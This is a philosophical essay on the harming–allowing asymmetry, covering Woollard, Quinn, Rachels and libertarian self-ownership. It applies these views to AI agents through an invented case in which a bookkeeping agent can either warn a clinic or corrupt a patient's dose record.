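# Self-ownership, property and the difference between harming and allowing harm, applied to AI agents

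## The harming–allowing asymmetry and what an AI agent acts with

Many people hold that harming someone is harder to justify than letting the same harm happen. Philosophers call this claim the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, or more plainly, the harming–allowing asymmetry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, if the claim is false, then anyone who accepts letting a patient die should not object to ending that patient's life in the same circumstances, and the failure to prevent millions of child deaths from malnutrition and measles should provoke an outcry. Consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, reject the claim, while almost all of their opponents accept it.

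Some explanations of the asymmetry start from ownership. Your body and possessions are yours, so other people may not intrude on them, and you need not use them to help others whenever you could. Philosophers devised these explanations for human beings, who have bodies and can own things. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running software or sending messages, to carry out a task. (Calling it an agent in this sense implies nothing about consciousness or moral responsibility.) It works with processors, accounts and money that belong to a company or a customer. Few authors have asked directly what the ownership explanations imply for such a system, so much of the answer has to be inferred from premises about people.

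### Bob, Victor and the boulder

The philosopher Fiona Woollard (2013) illustrates the asymmetry with two cases in *If This Is My Body*. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital at once.

In Non-Interpose, Victor is trapped, and nobody can free him without special equipment. A boulder is rolling towards him. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. He drives on, and the boulder kills Victor. In Push, the boulder sits in the road and blocks Bob's only route to the hospital. Bob pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

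Woollard observes that most people think Bob may keep his car out of the boulder's path but may not push the boulder onto Victor. In both cases Bob has the same motive, sparing Victor would require the same sacrifice, and Victor dies if Bob does not make it. The obvious remaining difference is that Bob harms Victor in Push but only allows him to be harmed in Non-Interpose.

The asymmetry has two halves, each illustrated by one of the boulder cases. The *constraint against doing harm* forbids Bob to push, even to save his own life. The *permission to allow harm* lets him refuse to put the car in the way, because he would lose so much by doing so. The constraint also holds when harming someone would prevent more harm overall. In a survey of the debate, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard imagines a mountain rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. The rescuer may drive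 past a third man in a boulder's path, since stopping would mean the other two die. But if the boulder blocks the road, the rescuer may not push it onto the third man to save the other two.

Woollard claims that the constraint on harming and the permission to allow harm both carry significant weight, but that strong enough considerations can override either. A morality could also contain one without the other. It might forbid Bob to push and still require him to give up his life in Non-Interpose, or it might let him refuse to help and also let him push. This matters for AI agents because an argument that removes an agent's permission to allow harm may leave the constraint on harming in place.

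If we gave up the whole asymmetry, according to Woollard, morality would have to become either far more permissive than people suppose, so that we could kill to protect our personal projects, or far more demanding, so that we would have to keep making sacrifices to save strangers. The philosopher Philippa Foot, whose work began the modern debate, pointed out that few people think buying a winter coat instead of donating to Oxfam is as bad as murdering somebody for the money to buy it.

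### Harming and acting

A person can allow harm by acting as well as by doing nothing. Jeff McMahan's case Theft, which Woollard quotes, is an example. A man, Other, will become disfigured unless he has an expensive operation within the week. He seizes the wallet of a wealthy man, Agent, which holds enough cash to pay for it. Agent chases him and takes the wallet back, and Other becomes disfigured.

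On Woollard's reading, Agent merely allowed the disfigurement, even though he clearly acted when he ran after Other and took the wallet out of his hands, because he only withdrew his own money from Other's use. If the wallet had been Other's to begin with, taking it in the same way would have counted as harming him. Philosophers still dispute this reading of cases like Theft. Warren Quinn, for example, also defends the asymmetry but bases his account of harming and allowing on the difference between action and inaction.

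An AI agent at work is nearly always acting, whether by issuing commands, writing files or sending requests. Even when it does nothing about a danger to someone, it is usually busy with its task. Asking whether the agent acted will therefore rarely distinguish harming from allowing harm.

The distinction between harming and allowing harm is also separate from intention. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed that person. Someone who lets a child drown to inherit the child's fortune has not killed the child, even though he wanted the child to die. The best-known argument against the asymmetry uses a case like the second.

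### The bathtub cases

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) attacked an American Medical Association policy that permitted doctors to stop extraordinary treatment of a dying patient but condemned mercy killing. He thought the policy rested on a distinction with no moral importance of its own, and he tried to isolate that distinction with two cases that differ in nothing else.

Rachels compares two men who would each inherit a large sum if a six-year-old cousin died. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones plans to do the same, but as he enters the bathroom the child slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the child's head back under if necessary, and the child drowns without his help. Rachels asks whether Jones behaved any better than Smith, and expects the answer no. If letting die were in itself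 less bad than killing, Jones could defend himself to some extent by saying that he only let the boy die, and Rachels finds that excuse grotesque. He concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference. A companion article, *Killing and Starving to Death* (Rachels 1979), extends the argument beyond medicine and calls the resulting view the Equivalence Thesis.

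Rachels also had a theory about why people believe killing is worse than letting die. Most of the killings people read about are murders for gain, while the best-known cases of letting die involve doctors with humane motives. He thought people judge the killings to be worse because of the motives, but attribute the difference to the act of killing itself.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, gives the reply most relevant to what follows. On his view, the asymmetry concerns what it takes to justify an act, which is a separate question from how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. His example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is the police search. Your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep ordinary citizens out, because the police can have good reasons for entering that a neighbour cannot. But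 that doesn't make an unjustified police break-in a lesser wrong than a burglary, and if anything it is worse. Blame depends mainly on motive and expected harm, and much less on how easily the right can be overridden.

This means that Smith's and Jones's conduct in the bathtub cases is equally wrong because neither has any justification. An inheritance justifies neither drowning a child nor watching one drown. The asymmetry appears only when the agent has a serious reason to harm or allow harm, and Rachels's cases include no such reason. In the boulder cases, Bob has one because his life is at stake, and the verdicts differ. Rachels's appeal to motive can't explain this difference, because Bob wants the same thing in both cases.

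Other critics challenge different parts of the argument. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equal. If killing one of them could bring the child back to life, she thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Shelly Kagan, who is himself critical of the asymmetry, questions the generalization from one pair of cases to all of them, because a factor that makes no difference in some settings may matter in others.

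Quinn's reply seems to me the sort that disarms a counterexample without proving the claim it was aimed at.

Quinn and Woollard both try to explain why harming should need more justification than allowing harm by appealing to what belongs to whom. Quinn appeals to each person's authority over his own body. Woollard appeals to protection against both causal imposition, in which other people's behaviour intrudes on what is yours, and normative imposition, in which their needs give them a claim to it.

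### What an AI agent acts with

Bob's belongings are his body and his car. Woollard counts the car as Bob's for this purpose even if he has rented or borrowed it, because what matters to her is who currently has the say over its use. The list is longer for an AI agent, and the say over the items on it is divided among several parties.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to trace a harmful agent back to the account behind it, describes a common way of running AI agents. One company hosts the language model and logs the input, output, time and account for each call. An operator holds an account with that company, builds the agent on its service, and controls the agent's objectives, standing instructions, tools and surrounding software. The host sees only the calls it receives, not what the agent then does in the world. Often the host is also the model's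 developer, but separate providers serve openly released models, and some operators run such a model entirely on their own machines.

Chocron and colleagues describe no user apart from the operator. Many services do have one, a customer who gives the agent tasks and supplies much of what it needs to carry them out. Developer, operator and user are together the agent's *principals*. With the user added, the usual holdings look roughly like this:

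| What the agent acts with | What it consists of | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The stored numbers that make up the trained model | The developer; for openly released models, anyone with a copy |
| Compute | Processors and processor time | The developer, or a cloud provider that rents them out; sometimes the operator |
| Instructions and tools | Standing prompts, connected software, the program that runs the agent | The operator |
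| Money | Prepaid budgets, card limits, balances | The user or the operator, whoever pays |
| Accounts | Logins, credentials, permissions | The operator for the model service; often the user for email, banking or tax |
| Data | Files, messages, records | The user, the operator or a third party |
| Machine body | A robot or a vehicle, where there is one | The person or company that bought or rented it |

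Holding one of these things gives no general right to control the others. A developer may hold the weights and have no right to spend the user's money, and a user may pay for an hour of processor time without acquiring any claim on the weights. The weights differ from a human body, though they may seem the closest thing an agent has to one, because a developer can hold them, copy them and run many copies at once, whereas Bob has one body and nobody else can hold it for him.

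An agent can also reach things that none of its principals own. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service with requests. The agent has access to that service, but the servers it ties up belong to a business that never hired it. Access to a thing does not make it yours, just as holding the wallet did not make the money Other's.

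### The clinic case

An invented example combines these holdings. A shopkeeper uses an AI agent to do her bookkeeping. The agent runs on a developer's servers, inside a service that an operator sells, and works through the shopkeeper's account with a budget she has prepaid. Its task is to complete her tax filing by a deadline, and she will be fined $200 if the filing is late. A nearby clinic is treating a patient called Ana.

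In *Warn*, the agent discovers that the clinic is about to give Ana a dangerous dose. The agent had no part in the mistake. It can alert the clinic, but doing so will use up the budget and make the filing late. If it carries on with the filing, Ana gets the dose.

In *Overwrite*, the clinic's record is correct and Ana is in no danger. The agent can finish the filing on time only in a way that will corrupt her dose record, and the clinic would then give her the same dangerous dose. The agent has the information to predict this. If it holds back, the filing will be late.

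In both cases, sparing Ana means a late filing and a $200 fine, and she is harmed if the agent carries on with the bookkeeping. The filing creates the danger in Overwrite, whereas in Warn it leaves in place a danger that came from elsewhere.

Suppose no AI is involved and the shopkeeper does her own books. The ownership explanations then apply to both people, because the money and working time are the shopkeeper's and the body at risk is Ana's. The shopkeeper should still warn the clinic, since $200 is very little compared with a dangerous dose, and Woollard accepts that in an emergency a person may have to let even their car be used to help a stranger and see it badly damaged. The asymmetry appears when the shopkeeper has more to lose. If warning the clinic would kill her, as stopping the boulder would have killed Bob, she may stay silent, but she may not corrupt Ana's record to save herself.

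When the agent is the one choosing, Ana's body is still hers and the record still belongs to the clinic. But the shopkeeper pays the fine and owns the budget, the operator owns the service, and the developer owns the servers and weights. When Bob declined to help Victor, he could point to his own life and his own car. Whose body and whose property could ground a difference between Warn and Overwrite for the agent?

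## Self-ownership as the ground of the asymmetry

To decide whose body or property matters when an AI agent chooses, we first need to know how ownership limits what a human may do and be required to do. Libertarian political philosophers give the most direct account. On their view, Bob may not crush Victor with a boulder, because Victor owns his body, and Victor cannot require Bob to put his own body in a boulder's way, because that body belongs to Bob.

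### Full ownership of oneself

John Locke wrote in the seventeenth century that every man has a property in his own person, and that nobody else has any right to it. The modern libertarian version comes mostly from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), although Nozick was less explicit about self-ownership than his reputation suggests. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, points out that Nozick also argued from the Kantian idea that nobody may sacrifice one person for the sake of a group.

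G. A. Cohen, a Marxist, gave the most influential statement of the self-ownership thesis in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), in order to argue against it. According to the thesis, each person has full and exclusive rights of control over her own body and powers, and therefore has no enforceable duty to serve anybody else unless she has agreed to. According to Sobel, the libertarians Michael Otsuka, Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne all adopted Cohen's account, with amendments.

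Vallentyne, in *Libertarianism, Self-Ownership and Consensual Killing*, holds that people literally own themselves, in the same way that somebody can own a car. Full ownership includes control over how the thing is used, protection against losing one's rights without consent, the power to sell, lend or give those rights away, and compensation from anyone who violates them. Control is the part relevant to harming. If Dora has full control of her body, nobody else may use it without her permission, she needs nobody else's permission to use it, and no further duty limits its use when everyone agrees. She still may not punch her neighbour, because the neighbour's body isn't hers, just as the owner of a baseball bat may not swing it at someone's head.

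Suppose Dora has two healthy kidneys and Carl will die without one of them. A surgeon could take one while she is under anaesthetic for something else. Dora would lose a little health and Carl would live, so a surgeon who only added up benefits would operate. But Dora owns her body, including her kidneys, and owning it includes deciding who may use it. She hasn't agreed, so the surgeon may not take the kidney, however much it would help Carl. This constraint against doing harm also covers Bob's boulder, since Victor never agreed to be crushed to clear a road.

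Now suppose Carl needs a month of nursing, and Dora is the only nurse within reach. Her strength and skill are as much hers as her kidney is. Carl would have a claim on them only if Dora gave him one, for instance by taking the job, and she has not. Nobody may force her to nurse him, and if he dies, she has taken nothing from him, because her work was never his. This looks like the permission to allow harm, which the kidney case also seems to support, since Dora may keep the organ even though Carl will die without it. Nozick applied the same reasoning to earnings and compared taxing them with forced labour.

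Full self-ownership is much stronger than the asymmetry it would explain. Woollard allows weighty considerations to override the asymmetry, whereas Vallentyne holds that forcing a medical experiment on one person is wrong even if it would eliminate a widespread disease and avert a social disaster. He grants that someone might have reason, all things considered, to do it anyway, but that person would still act wrongly and would owe the victim an apology and compensation. He also concedes that his view conflicts with common sense and that few readers will be convinced.

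The self-ownership thesis covers bodies and abilities, and libertarians disagree about how people come to own anything else. Right-libertarians such as Nozick let people take unowned natural resources as private property without paying others anything significant. Left-libertarians hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Vallentyne favours a version in which anyone who appropriates land or minerals must keep paying rent for them into a social fund. So a person's title to a car or a rack of processors does not follow from self-ownership alone.

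### Why a right to refuse is not yet a permission

If Dora has no enforceable duty to nurse Carl, nobody may force her to, but she might still act wrongly by staying at home. To support the asymmetry, the argument must also show that staying at home is permissible, because most people think Bob acts permissibly when he drives past Victor, not merely that the police should leave him alone.

Muñoz concludes in *From Rights to Prerogatives* that rights against other people cannot close the gap on their own. Suppose everybody promises not to stop the members of a sect from feeding their children a harmful herb. The members now have a right against interference, but feeding the children the herb is as wrong as it was before. It is also not enough that nobody has a right to the agent's help. Nobody owns the moon, so dumping sludge on it violates no one's rights, but ruining it is still wrong. Similarly,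 Dora might be wrong to keep her kidney even if Carl has no right to it.

Vallentyne closes the gap by defining a full owner as someone who has no duties concerning the use of what she owns, whether owed to particular people or impersonal, like the duty that protects the moon. But anyone who doubts that Dora may refuse will also doubt that she has control rights of that kind.

Muñoz builds on an argument of Shelly Kagan's to make a stranger proposal, that Dora's rights over her body hold against everybody, including Dora. Both she and the surgeon need her consent, but she gives her own by deciding to donate, so donating never violates her rights. If she decides against it, her right stays in force and counts against donating, just as it counts against the surgeon's operating. This would explain why "It's mine" is a natural reply to someone who demands her kidney, much as "It's theirs" would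 be to someone who demands that she steal a stranger's.

The classic objection to rights against oneself is that nobody can release herself from an obligation. Muñoz answers that people do this all the time, as when a student who has to sit an exam ends that obligation by dropping the class. His account also gives the permission limited weight, so Dora would have to give up her kidney if it could save a thousand people. This fits the asymmetry better than Vallentyne's absolutism does. Muñoz does not claim to have settled the matter. Opponents of consequentialism must either accept these unfamiliar rights or concede that the constraint and the permission have different grounds. If the grounds are different, whatever justifies the constraint on an agent may not give it permission to withhold help.

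### Quinn's argument from having a say

Quinn defends the asymmetry from a weaker premise than the libertarians do. His argument requires only that people's bodies are theirs in some sense that matters morally, whether they own them as they own cars or possess them in some more basic way.

He argues against a morality that treats killing and letting die alike, and that therefore permits harming someone whenever others would gain more than that person would lose. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, a man is trapped on a road that rescuers must use to reach other people. Suppose he would lose 10 units of well-being if he were run over. Under such a morality, the rescuers may drive over him if the people further along would gain 12 units, but must stop if they would gain only 8.

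When the others would gain 8, the man is safe because their gain is smaller than his loss, and he would be just as safe if he had no authority over his body. When they would gain 12, his refusal changes nothing. Under this morality his refusal never makes a difference, so he has no real say. Quinn concludes that his body "seems rather to belong to the human community", which may use it wherever it does the most good. To have a say, the man must sometimes be able to stop the rescuers even though the others would gain 12.

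The man's power to waive the right is important to this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a rule that made harming him equally wrong even when he asked to be harmed would protect his body without giving him any special authority over it.

Quinn concludes that negative rights (against interference) take precedence over positive rights (to aid). Morality cannot satisfy everybody's wishes, because some of them conflict. In the encyclopedia's example, Susan wishes to marry Paul, but Paul does not wish to marry her. Some class of wishes has to come first, and Quinn thinks it would be incoherent to put claims to aid ahead of claims to non-interference.

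The following example, which is not Quinn's, shows how such a ranking could go wrong. Dora now has one working kidney and Carl has none. If Carl's claim to aid outranks Dora's claim to be left alone, a surgeon should move the kidney from her to him. But then Dora has none and Carl wants to be left alone, so by the same ranking the surgeon should move it back. Under this ranking, neither of them is ever entitled to keep the kidney.

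The loop does not prove incoherence, because adding a rule against reversing a transfer would stop it. Woollard cites Alan Strudler and David Wasserman's *The First Dogma of Deontology* (1995) as a criticism of Quinn's incoherence argument. Quinn's case does not depend on that argument, however. A morality that ranked aid above non-interference would protect the trapped man even less than one that weighed the two equally, because the rescuers might then be allowed to run him over for a gain of only 8. If his body is not really his when the two count equally, it can hardly be his when aid counts for more, whether or not that ranking is coherent.

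### Some protection, but which?

Frances Howard-Snyder, who wrote the 2002 version of the encyclopedia's entry, found a more serious weakness. Quinn shows that a person needs some protection that other people's greater needs cannot defeat, but she objects that he has not shown why this protection should follow the line between harming and allowing harm. One could divide rights differently, for example into rights over the upper half of the body and rights over the lower half, and give the first set priority in every conflict.

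By the same reasoning, if nobody may injure the man on the road above the waist, whatever others would gain, then he has a genuine say over part of his body, and his refusal can stop the rescuers from driving over his chest. This rule is absurd, and Howard-Snyder agrees that it seems arbitrary and wasteful. But Howard-Snyder thinks the rationale for it is no worse than the one Quinn gives, because Quinn's argument identifies nothing about negative rights that makes them especially worth respecting.

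Woollard accepts this objection and extends it to similar ownership arguments by Jan Narveson and Eric Mack. She answers that nothing can belong to someone who lacks protection from causal and normative imposition. The objection does not save the view that killing and letting die are morally alike, since the trapped man still has no say under that view. But it does mean that Quinn's argument alone only partly establishes the asymmetry.

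The argument is also one-sided, because Quinn starts from the trapped man's wish to keep others off his body and says little about what the rescuers may do with theirs. Ownership normally includes using a thing as well as excluding others from it, and Woollard notes that Frances Kamm makes this point in criticizing Quinn. Quinn reaches the permission to allow harm indirectly, by treating a claim to aid as the weaker kind of claim. Refusing aid therefore takes less to justify, and a heavy burden on the agent may be enough.

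### Itchy skin and aeroplanes

The libertarian version has a difficulty that Quinn's largely escapes. If people own their bodies as strictly as Vallentyne believes, it seems nobody may even light a fire. Peter Railton developed this objection in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*. He argued that people are connected by a shared environment, so a morality in which each person is free within his own boundaries and absolutely constrained by everyone else's does not fit them.

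Sobel sharpens the objection with an imaginary pollutant. Driving, flying, mowing the lawn and making toasters all release it, and its only effect is a yearly itch that is annoying at worst. But the pollutant lands on people's skin without their permission, and they own their skin. If the size of a harm makes no difference to the strength of the right against it, then justifying one itch takes as much social good as justifying the theft of a kidney. Since the pollutant reaches a great many people, almost everything that produces it becomes impermissible. The libertarian Murray Rothbard was willing to say that the law should forbid anyone to pollute the air. Nozick resisted that conclusion because such a society would hardly be free.

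Risks are even harder to avoid than pollution. Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* gives the example of a plane that has a one in a trillion chance of crashing onto the person below. Throwing a stick for a dog carries a tiny chance of hitting somebody out of sight. Property outside the body raises the same problem. An AI agent that emails a stranger takes up a few kilobytes of storage that the stranger owns or rents. If rights over all property were equally strict, an unwanted message would need as much justification as wiping the disk.

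Nozick saw that his own tradition ruled out setting a threshold for risk. Under such a threshold, an action would violate someone's rights only if its expected harm (the probability of the harm multiplied by its size) exceeded a fixed amount. But natural-rights theorists hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. The loss is certain, so the expected harm is one penny, and the threshold must be lower than that. The same reasoning applies to a pin, or to anything worth even less, so there is no principled place to set the threshold above zero, and any risk of harm would count as a violation.

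Sobel argues that counting only the risks that turn into actual harm would do nothing about the itching, which really happens. It would also make it hard to explain what is wrong with playing Russian roulette on an unwilling person when the chamber turns out to be empty.

Nozick's own solution was compensation. On Sobel's reading, he allowed people to cross one another's boundaries, even when they planned to, if they paid the owner enough to leave her no worse off in her own judgment. A factory could then pollute if it paid the people affected. But if it didn't pay, causing even a trivial itch would again be a full violation that only a catastrophe could excuse, and it is hardly practical to pay everyone whom a lawnmower or campfire slightly affects. Without further limits, the rule would also threaten the protection that made self-ownership attractive, because a surgeon could take Dora's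 kidney without her consent if he paid her enough.

Sobel thinks the only promising repair is to let the strength of the right vary with the seriousness of the intrusion. You may take someone's tennis racket without asking if that is the only way to save a man's life, but you may not take their kidney. Modest benefits would be enough to justify small intrusions, so driving and lighting fires would be permissible again. Such a theory can still forbid imposing a serious harm on one person to spare others five times as much harm.

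The repair creates other problems for libertarians. Sobel points out that it would often permit taxing people who would barely miss the money to help those who badly need it. It also requires some measure of how serious an intrusion is. Using the owner's own concern as the measure gives her little protection for a liberty she cares little about, but Sobel thinks a measure that ignores her concern abandons the idea that she is the one who decides.

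For the harming–allowing asymmetry, however, these drawbacks are small. Someone can believe that Bob may not push the boulder onto Victor without taking a view on income tax. Quinn's argument requires only that a person's refusal should sometimes prevail against greater needs, not that every intrusion should count equally. Woollard also makes room for small intrusions. She remarks that her ears still belong to her even if other people may speak without worrying about the tiny vibrations in her eardrums.

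Strict self-ownership is also too permissive about allowing harm. If Dora has no duties concerning the use of her own body, she does nothing wrong by refusing to throw a drowning man a life preserver that is within reach. Some sympathizers have tried to soften this. Sobel reports that Otsuka, who believes people have strict rights even over their own hair, seems to favor a luxury tax on self-owned things that nobody needs for a decent life, if it would keep others from freezing to death. Duty-sensitive self-ownership, proposed in 2019, includes limited duties to help others. Such duties bring self-ownership closer to Woollard's version of the asymmetry by narrowing the permission to allow harm without changing the constraint against doing harm.

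### The victim's body and the agent's

The premises in these arguments are about two different people, which is easy to miss when both are human and have bodies.

| Premise | Whose body or powers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use a person's body without his consent | The victim's | The constraint against doing harm |
| A person's refusal can prevail even when others would gain more | The victim's | The constraint against doing harm |
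| A claim to non-interference is stronger than a claim to aid | The victim's | The constraint; it also makes refusing aid easier to justify |
| Nobody has a claim on a person's body or labour unless she has granted one | The agent's | Freedom from forced service |
| A person's right over her own body counts against the reasons for sacrificing it | The agent's | The permission to allow harm |

If a robot controlled by an AI takes the surgeon's place, the first three premises do not change. Dora's kidney is still hers if a machine removes it, and her refusal has the same force. None of the arguments for the constraint depends on the surgeon having a body of his own.

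When an AI agent takes the nurse's place, the last two premises apply only if the AI has a body or powers that belong to it, which is a separate question. Vallentyne says that a scientist would not own a robot she had built if it were autonomous and sentient. The third premise is not enough without the other two. Quinn makes the claim to aid weaker than the claim to non-interference, but even a weak claim should be met when there is no reason against it. When Bob drives past Victor, Bob's own life is the reason against meeting Victor's claim. An AI agent can justify declining to help only if helping would bring some comparable loss to it or to the people it works for.

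## Woollard's account of imposition and belonging

Woollard answers Howard-Snyder's objection to Quinn by treating each half of the asymmetry as protection against a kind of imposition. She takes this idea from Frances Kamm.

### Who imposes first

In a passage of *Morality, Mortality* (1996) that Woollard discusses, Kamm compares two drivers who each swerve into a tree, one to avoid hitting a pedestrian and the other to save somebody's life. Suppose both drivers suffer the same loss. If the first driver kept going, he would impose on a pedestrian who had not imposed on him, so by swerving he avoids imposing first. The rescuing driver threatens nobody. If she is morally required to wreck her car anyway, she is imposed on first, for the sake of the person in danger.

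According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm also holds that someone an agent lets die loses only the life he would have had through the agent's help at that time. In Non-Interpose, Victor will die unless he can use Bob's car, so if Bob refuses, Victor loses only what the car would have provided. In Push, Victor would have gone on living without Bob's help. Kamm thinks a person has a stronger claim, relative to the agent, to what he has independently of the agent's current efforts.

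Some killings share these features, and Kamm regards them as morally equivalent to letting die. A possible example involves a patient who survives only because his blood circulates through Dora's body. She can free herself only by a procedure that kills him. He would lose only the life her body was giving him, and otherwise she would have to go on supporting him.

Bob may die if he obeys a rule against pushing the boulder. Kamm's remark about the drivers doesn't explain why that rule imposes on him less than a duty to rescue Victor would. Woollard thinks the answer depends on how an agent's behaviour is connected to a harm.

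### The sequence that leads to a harm

Woollard's analysis develops Philippa Foot's idea that an agent does harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going, and allows harm by failing to stop such a sequence or by removing an obstacle to it. A coroner picks out a sequence of this kind when he states what somebody died of.

*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* defends this approach but finds it incomplete. Readers often take Foot to mean that an agent allows harm only when the danger existed before he acted. Quinn described a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man let him die, although it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger when the man left. So whether the danger came first can't be decisive. The harmful sequence has to be independent of the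 agent in some other way, which Foot did not specify. It can't be causal independence, because if the harm would have unfolded identically whatever the agent did, it would be odd to say that he did it or allowed it.

Woollard divides the facts on which a harm depends into those that are part of the sequence leading to the harm and those that are *background conditions*. In Push, the sequence consists of the facts that Bob pushed the boulder, it rolled down the slope, it hit Victor, and Victor died. Victor's death also depended on there being no wall in the boulder's path, but this is a background condition. An agent does harm if some relevant fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence. He merely allows harm if every relevant fact about his behaviour is a background condition.

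Woollard calls a fact *substantial* if it is suited to be part of a sequence. The main kind is the positive fact, a fact that something is the case. Negative facts, such as the absence of a wall, are normally background.

Jonathan Bennett distinguished positive facts from negative ones by how many of the ways a person could move at a given moment would make them true. Only a few of the ways Bob could move would count as pushing the boulder, so "Bob pushed the boulder" is positive. Almost all of them would leave the car out of the boulder's path, so "Bob did not interpose the car" is negative. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is probably the set of commands it could issue at a given moment. In the clinic case, very few of those would corrupt Ana's dose record, so corrupting it is a positive fact about the agent. Almost all would leave the clinic unwarned, so not warning it is a negative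 fact.

Bennett's test gives strange results in some contrived cases. In an example from Quinn, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dust will settle on a circuit and set off a fatal explosion unless Henry moves. Almost any movement would prevent the explosion, so under the test staying still counts as positive, and Henry seems to kill by doing nothing. Woollard does not commit herself to the test, but uses it to show that some workable distinction between positive and negative facts exists.

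Even a positive fact about the agent can be mere background. Suppose Bob's car is already standing in the boulder's path, and he drives it away to get to the hospital. He has certainly acted, but his driving matters to Victor's death only because it left the path clear. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, his driving off would have made no difference to Victor. Woollard concludes that Bob's action contributes to the death solely through the absence of a barrier, so he merely allows it. (She classifies the case differently if the car is Victor's.)

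A further condition excludes harms that come about only through a string of unlikely coincidences or entirely through another person's independent will. Bennett's example of a case that meets this condition is a poisoner whose servant innocently delivers the food. The poisoner does the harm because the causal chain runs through the servant's action but not through his will. Woollard adds that Queen Elizabeth I killed Mary Queen of Scots although an executioner swung the axe, because he acted on Elizabeth's orders and his will was not independent enough of hers.

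This account clearly distinguishes the two versions of the clinic case. In Overwrite, the agent alters the record, which then shows the wrong dose. A nurse who trusts the record gives that dose, and it harms Ana. Like the servant, the nurse does not know what she is delivering. The agent's behaviour is part of the sequence, so the agent does harm. In Warn, the sequence begins with somebody else's mistake, and the agent is relevant only because it sent no message, so it allows harm. This classification does not require the agent to be conscious or open to blame.

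### Causal and normative imposition

Woollard can now define the two kinds of imposition:

- An agent *causally imposes* on a victim when a chain of substantial facts leads from the agent's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim.
- A victim *normatively imposes* on an agent when morality requires the agent to make some substantial fact about his own body or resources hold for the victim's sake.

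When Bob pushes the boulder, a chain of substantial facts connects his hands to Victor's body. The constraint against doing harm forbids this causal imposition. If Bob had a duty to drive his car into the boulder's path, Victor's need would determine where Bob had to put his car. The permission to allow harm protects Bob from that normative imposition.

This also explains why the rule against pushing does not impose on Bob in the same way. He can obey it by sitting in the car, walking into the woods or doing almost anything else. He may die because the rule stops him from getting past the boulder, but it does not require him to use his body or car for Victor. A duty to rescue Victor would leave Bob very few ways to comply. Bennett thought it obvious that the number of ways to comply has no moral significance. Woollard replies that it matters a great deal to someone who wants to use his own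 body and possessions for his own purposes.

By definition, causal imposition requires something that belongs to the victim, whereas normative imposition requires a body or resources that belong to the agent.

### What it takes for something to belong to a person

Belonging, in Woollard's sense, is a moral relation rather than a legal one, and it requires less than ownership. If Bob has borrowed a car from a neutral third party, he can't sell it, destroy it or keep it, and he may have no right to lend it. But he has a privileged say over how people use it now, which is all that belonging requires.

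Woollard explains what this say involves by drawing on the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré, whose essay *Ownership* (1961) lists the standard rights of an owner. She thinks belonging needs two of them. The *right to possess* is the right to have exclusive control of a thing and to keep it without interference. The *right to use* is the right to enjoy the thing oneself.

The right to possess protects people from what others do, but does not entitle them to others' help. If you get soaked in a sudden rainstorm while your neighbour holds a spare umbrella, she has not infringed your authority over your body, because you have no authority over the weather or her umbrella. But you do have the authority to keep her activity from intruding on what belongs to you, and causal imposition is such an intrusion.

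Exclusive control of a thing doesn't make it yours if you can't use it for your own purposes. Woollard makes this point in her book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), which Blair (2015) reviewed in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. Suppose nobody may touch your car without permission, but each morning before driving to work you have to check whether anyone needs it more than you do. The car would not really be yours. The right to use it must therefore include protection from normative imposition, meaning at least some demands to put it at other people's service.

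The whole argument is short:

1. A thing genuinely belongs to a person only if others may not causally impose on him with respect to it, unless something weighty overrides his protection.
2. It genuinely belongs to him only if he has similar protection against normative imposition.
3. The constraint against doing harm gives people the protection in step 1, and the permission to allow harm gives them the protection in step 2.
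4. So if anything genuinely belongs to people, morality must contain some form of the harming–allowing asymmetry.

Woollard presents her conclusion as conditional. She thinks the condition is plainly true, because a person's body belongs to him even if nothing else does. She admits that people may challenge the claim about bodies, but regards it as progress to have shown that anyone who rejects the asymmetry must deny it.

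The argument supports different forms of the asymmetry depending on what belongs to whom. People who accept the argument but disagree about property will therefore disagree about some constraints and permissions.

The protections in steps 1 and 2 are strong but not absolute. A stranger's emergency may override your say over your car, but the protection can't disappear whenever the stakes are high. If Bob were required to give up his life to save Victor, or were allowed to crush Victor to save himself, then in Woollard's view their bodies would be their own in name only.

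Protection is also stronger for bodies than for other things. Woollard suggests that this could explain why people often judge action more harshly than inaction, even when both merely allow harm. In McMahan's case of the stolen wallet, a duty to leave the wallet with the thief would take only the owner's money, whereas a duty to carry the thief to hospital would make demands on the owner's body. If bodily impositions are harder to justify, a person is sometimes permitted to refuse to act for someone else's sake even where he would have to let them keep some of his money.

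### Objections to the argument from belonging

Some legal theorists regard ownership as a loose bundle of rights with no essential core. A landowner may have to admit government officials, and zoning rules may forbid her to open a shop, yet the land is still hers. If belonging is just as loose, a thing could belong to someone who had no protection against imposition. Woollard replies that belonging does have a core, which is that the thing is there for a particular person's use. Exceptions are possible, as when the council digs up your garden to repair the pipes, but each needs a good reason, and together they must not reduce your authority so much that the garden is no longer really yours.

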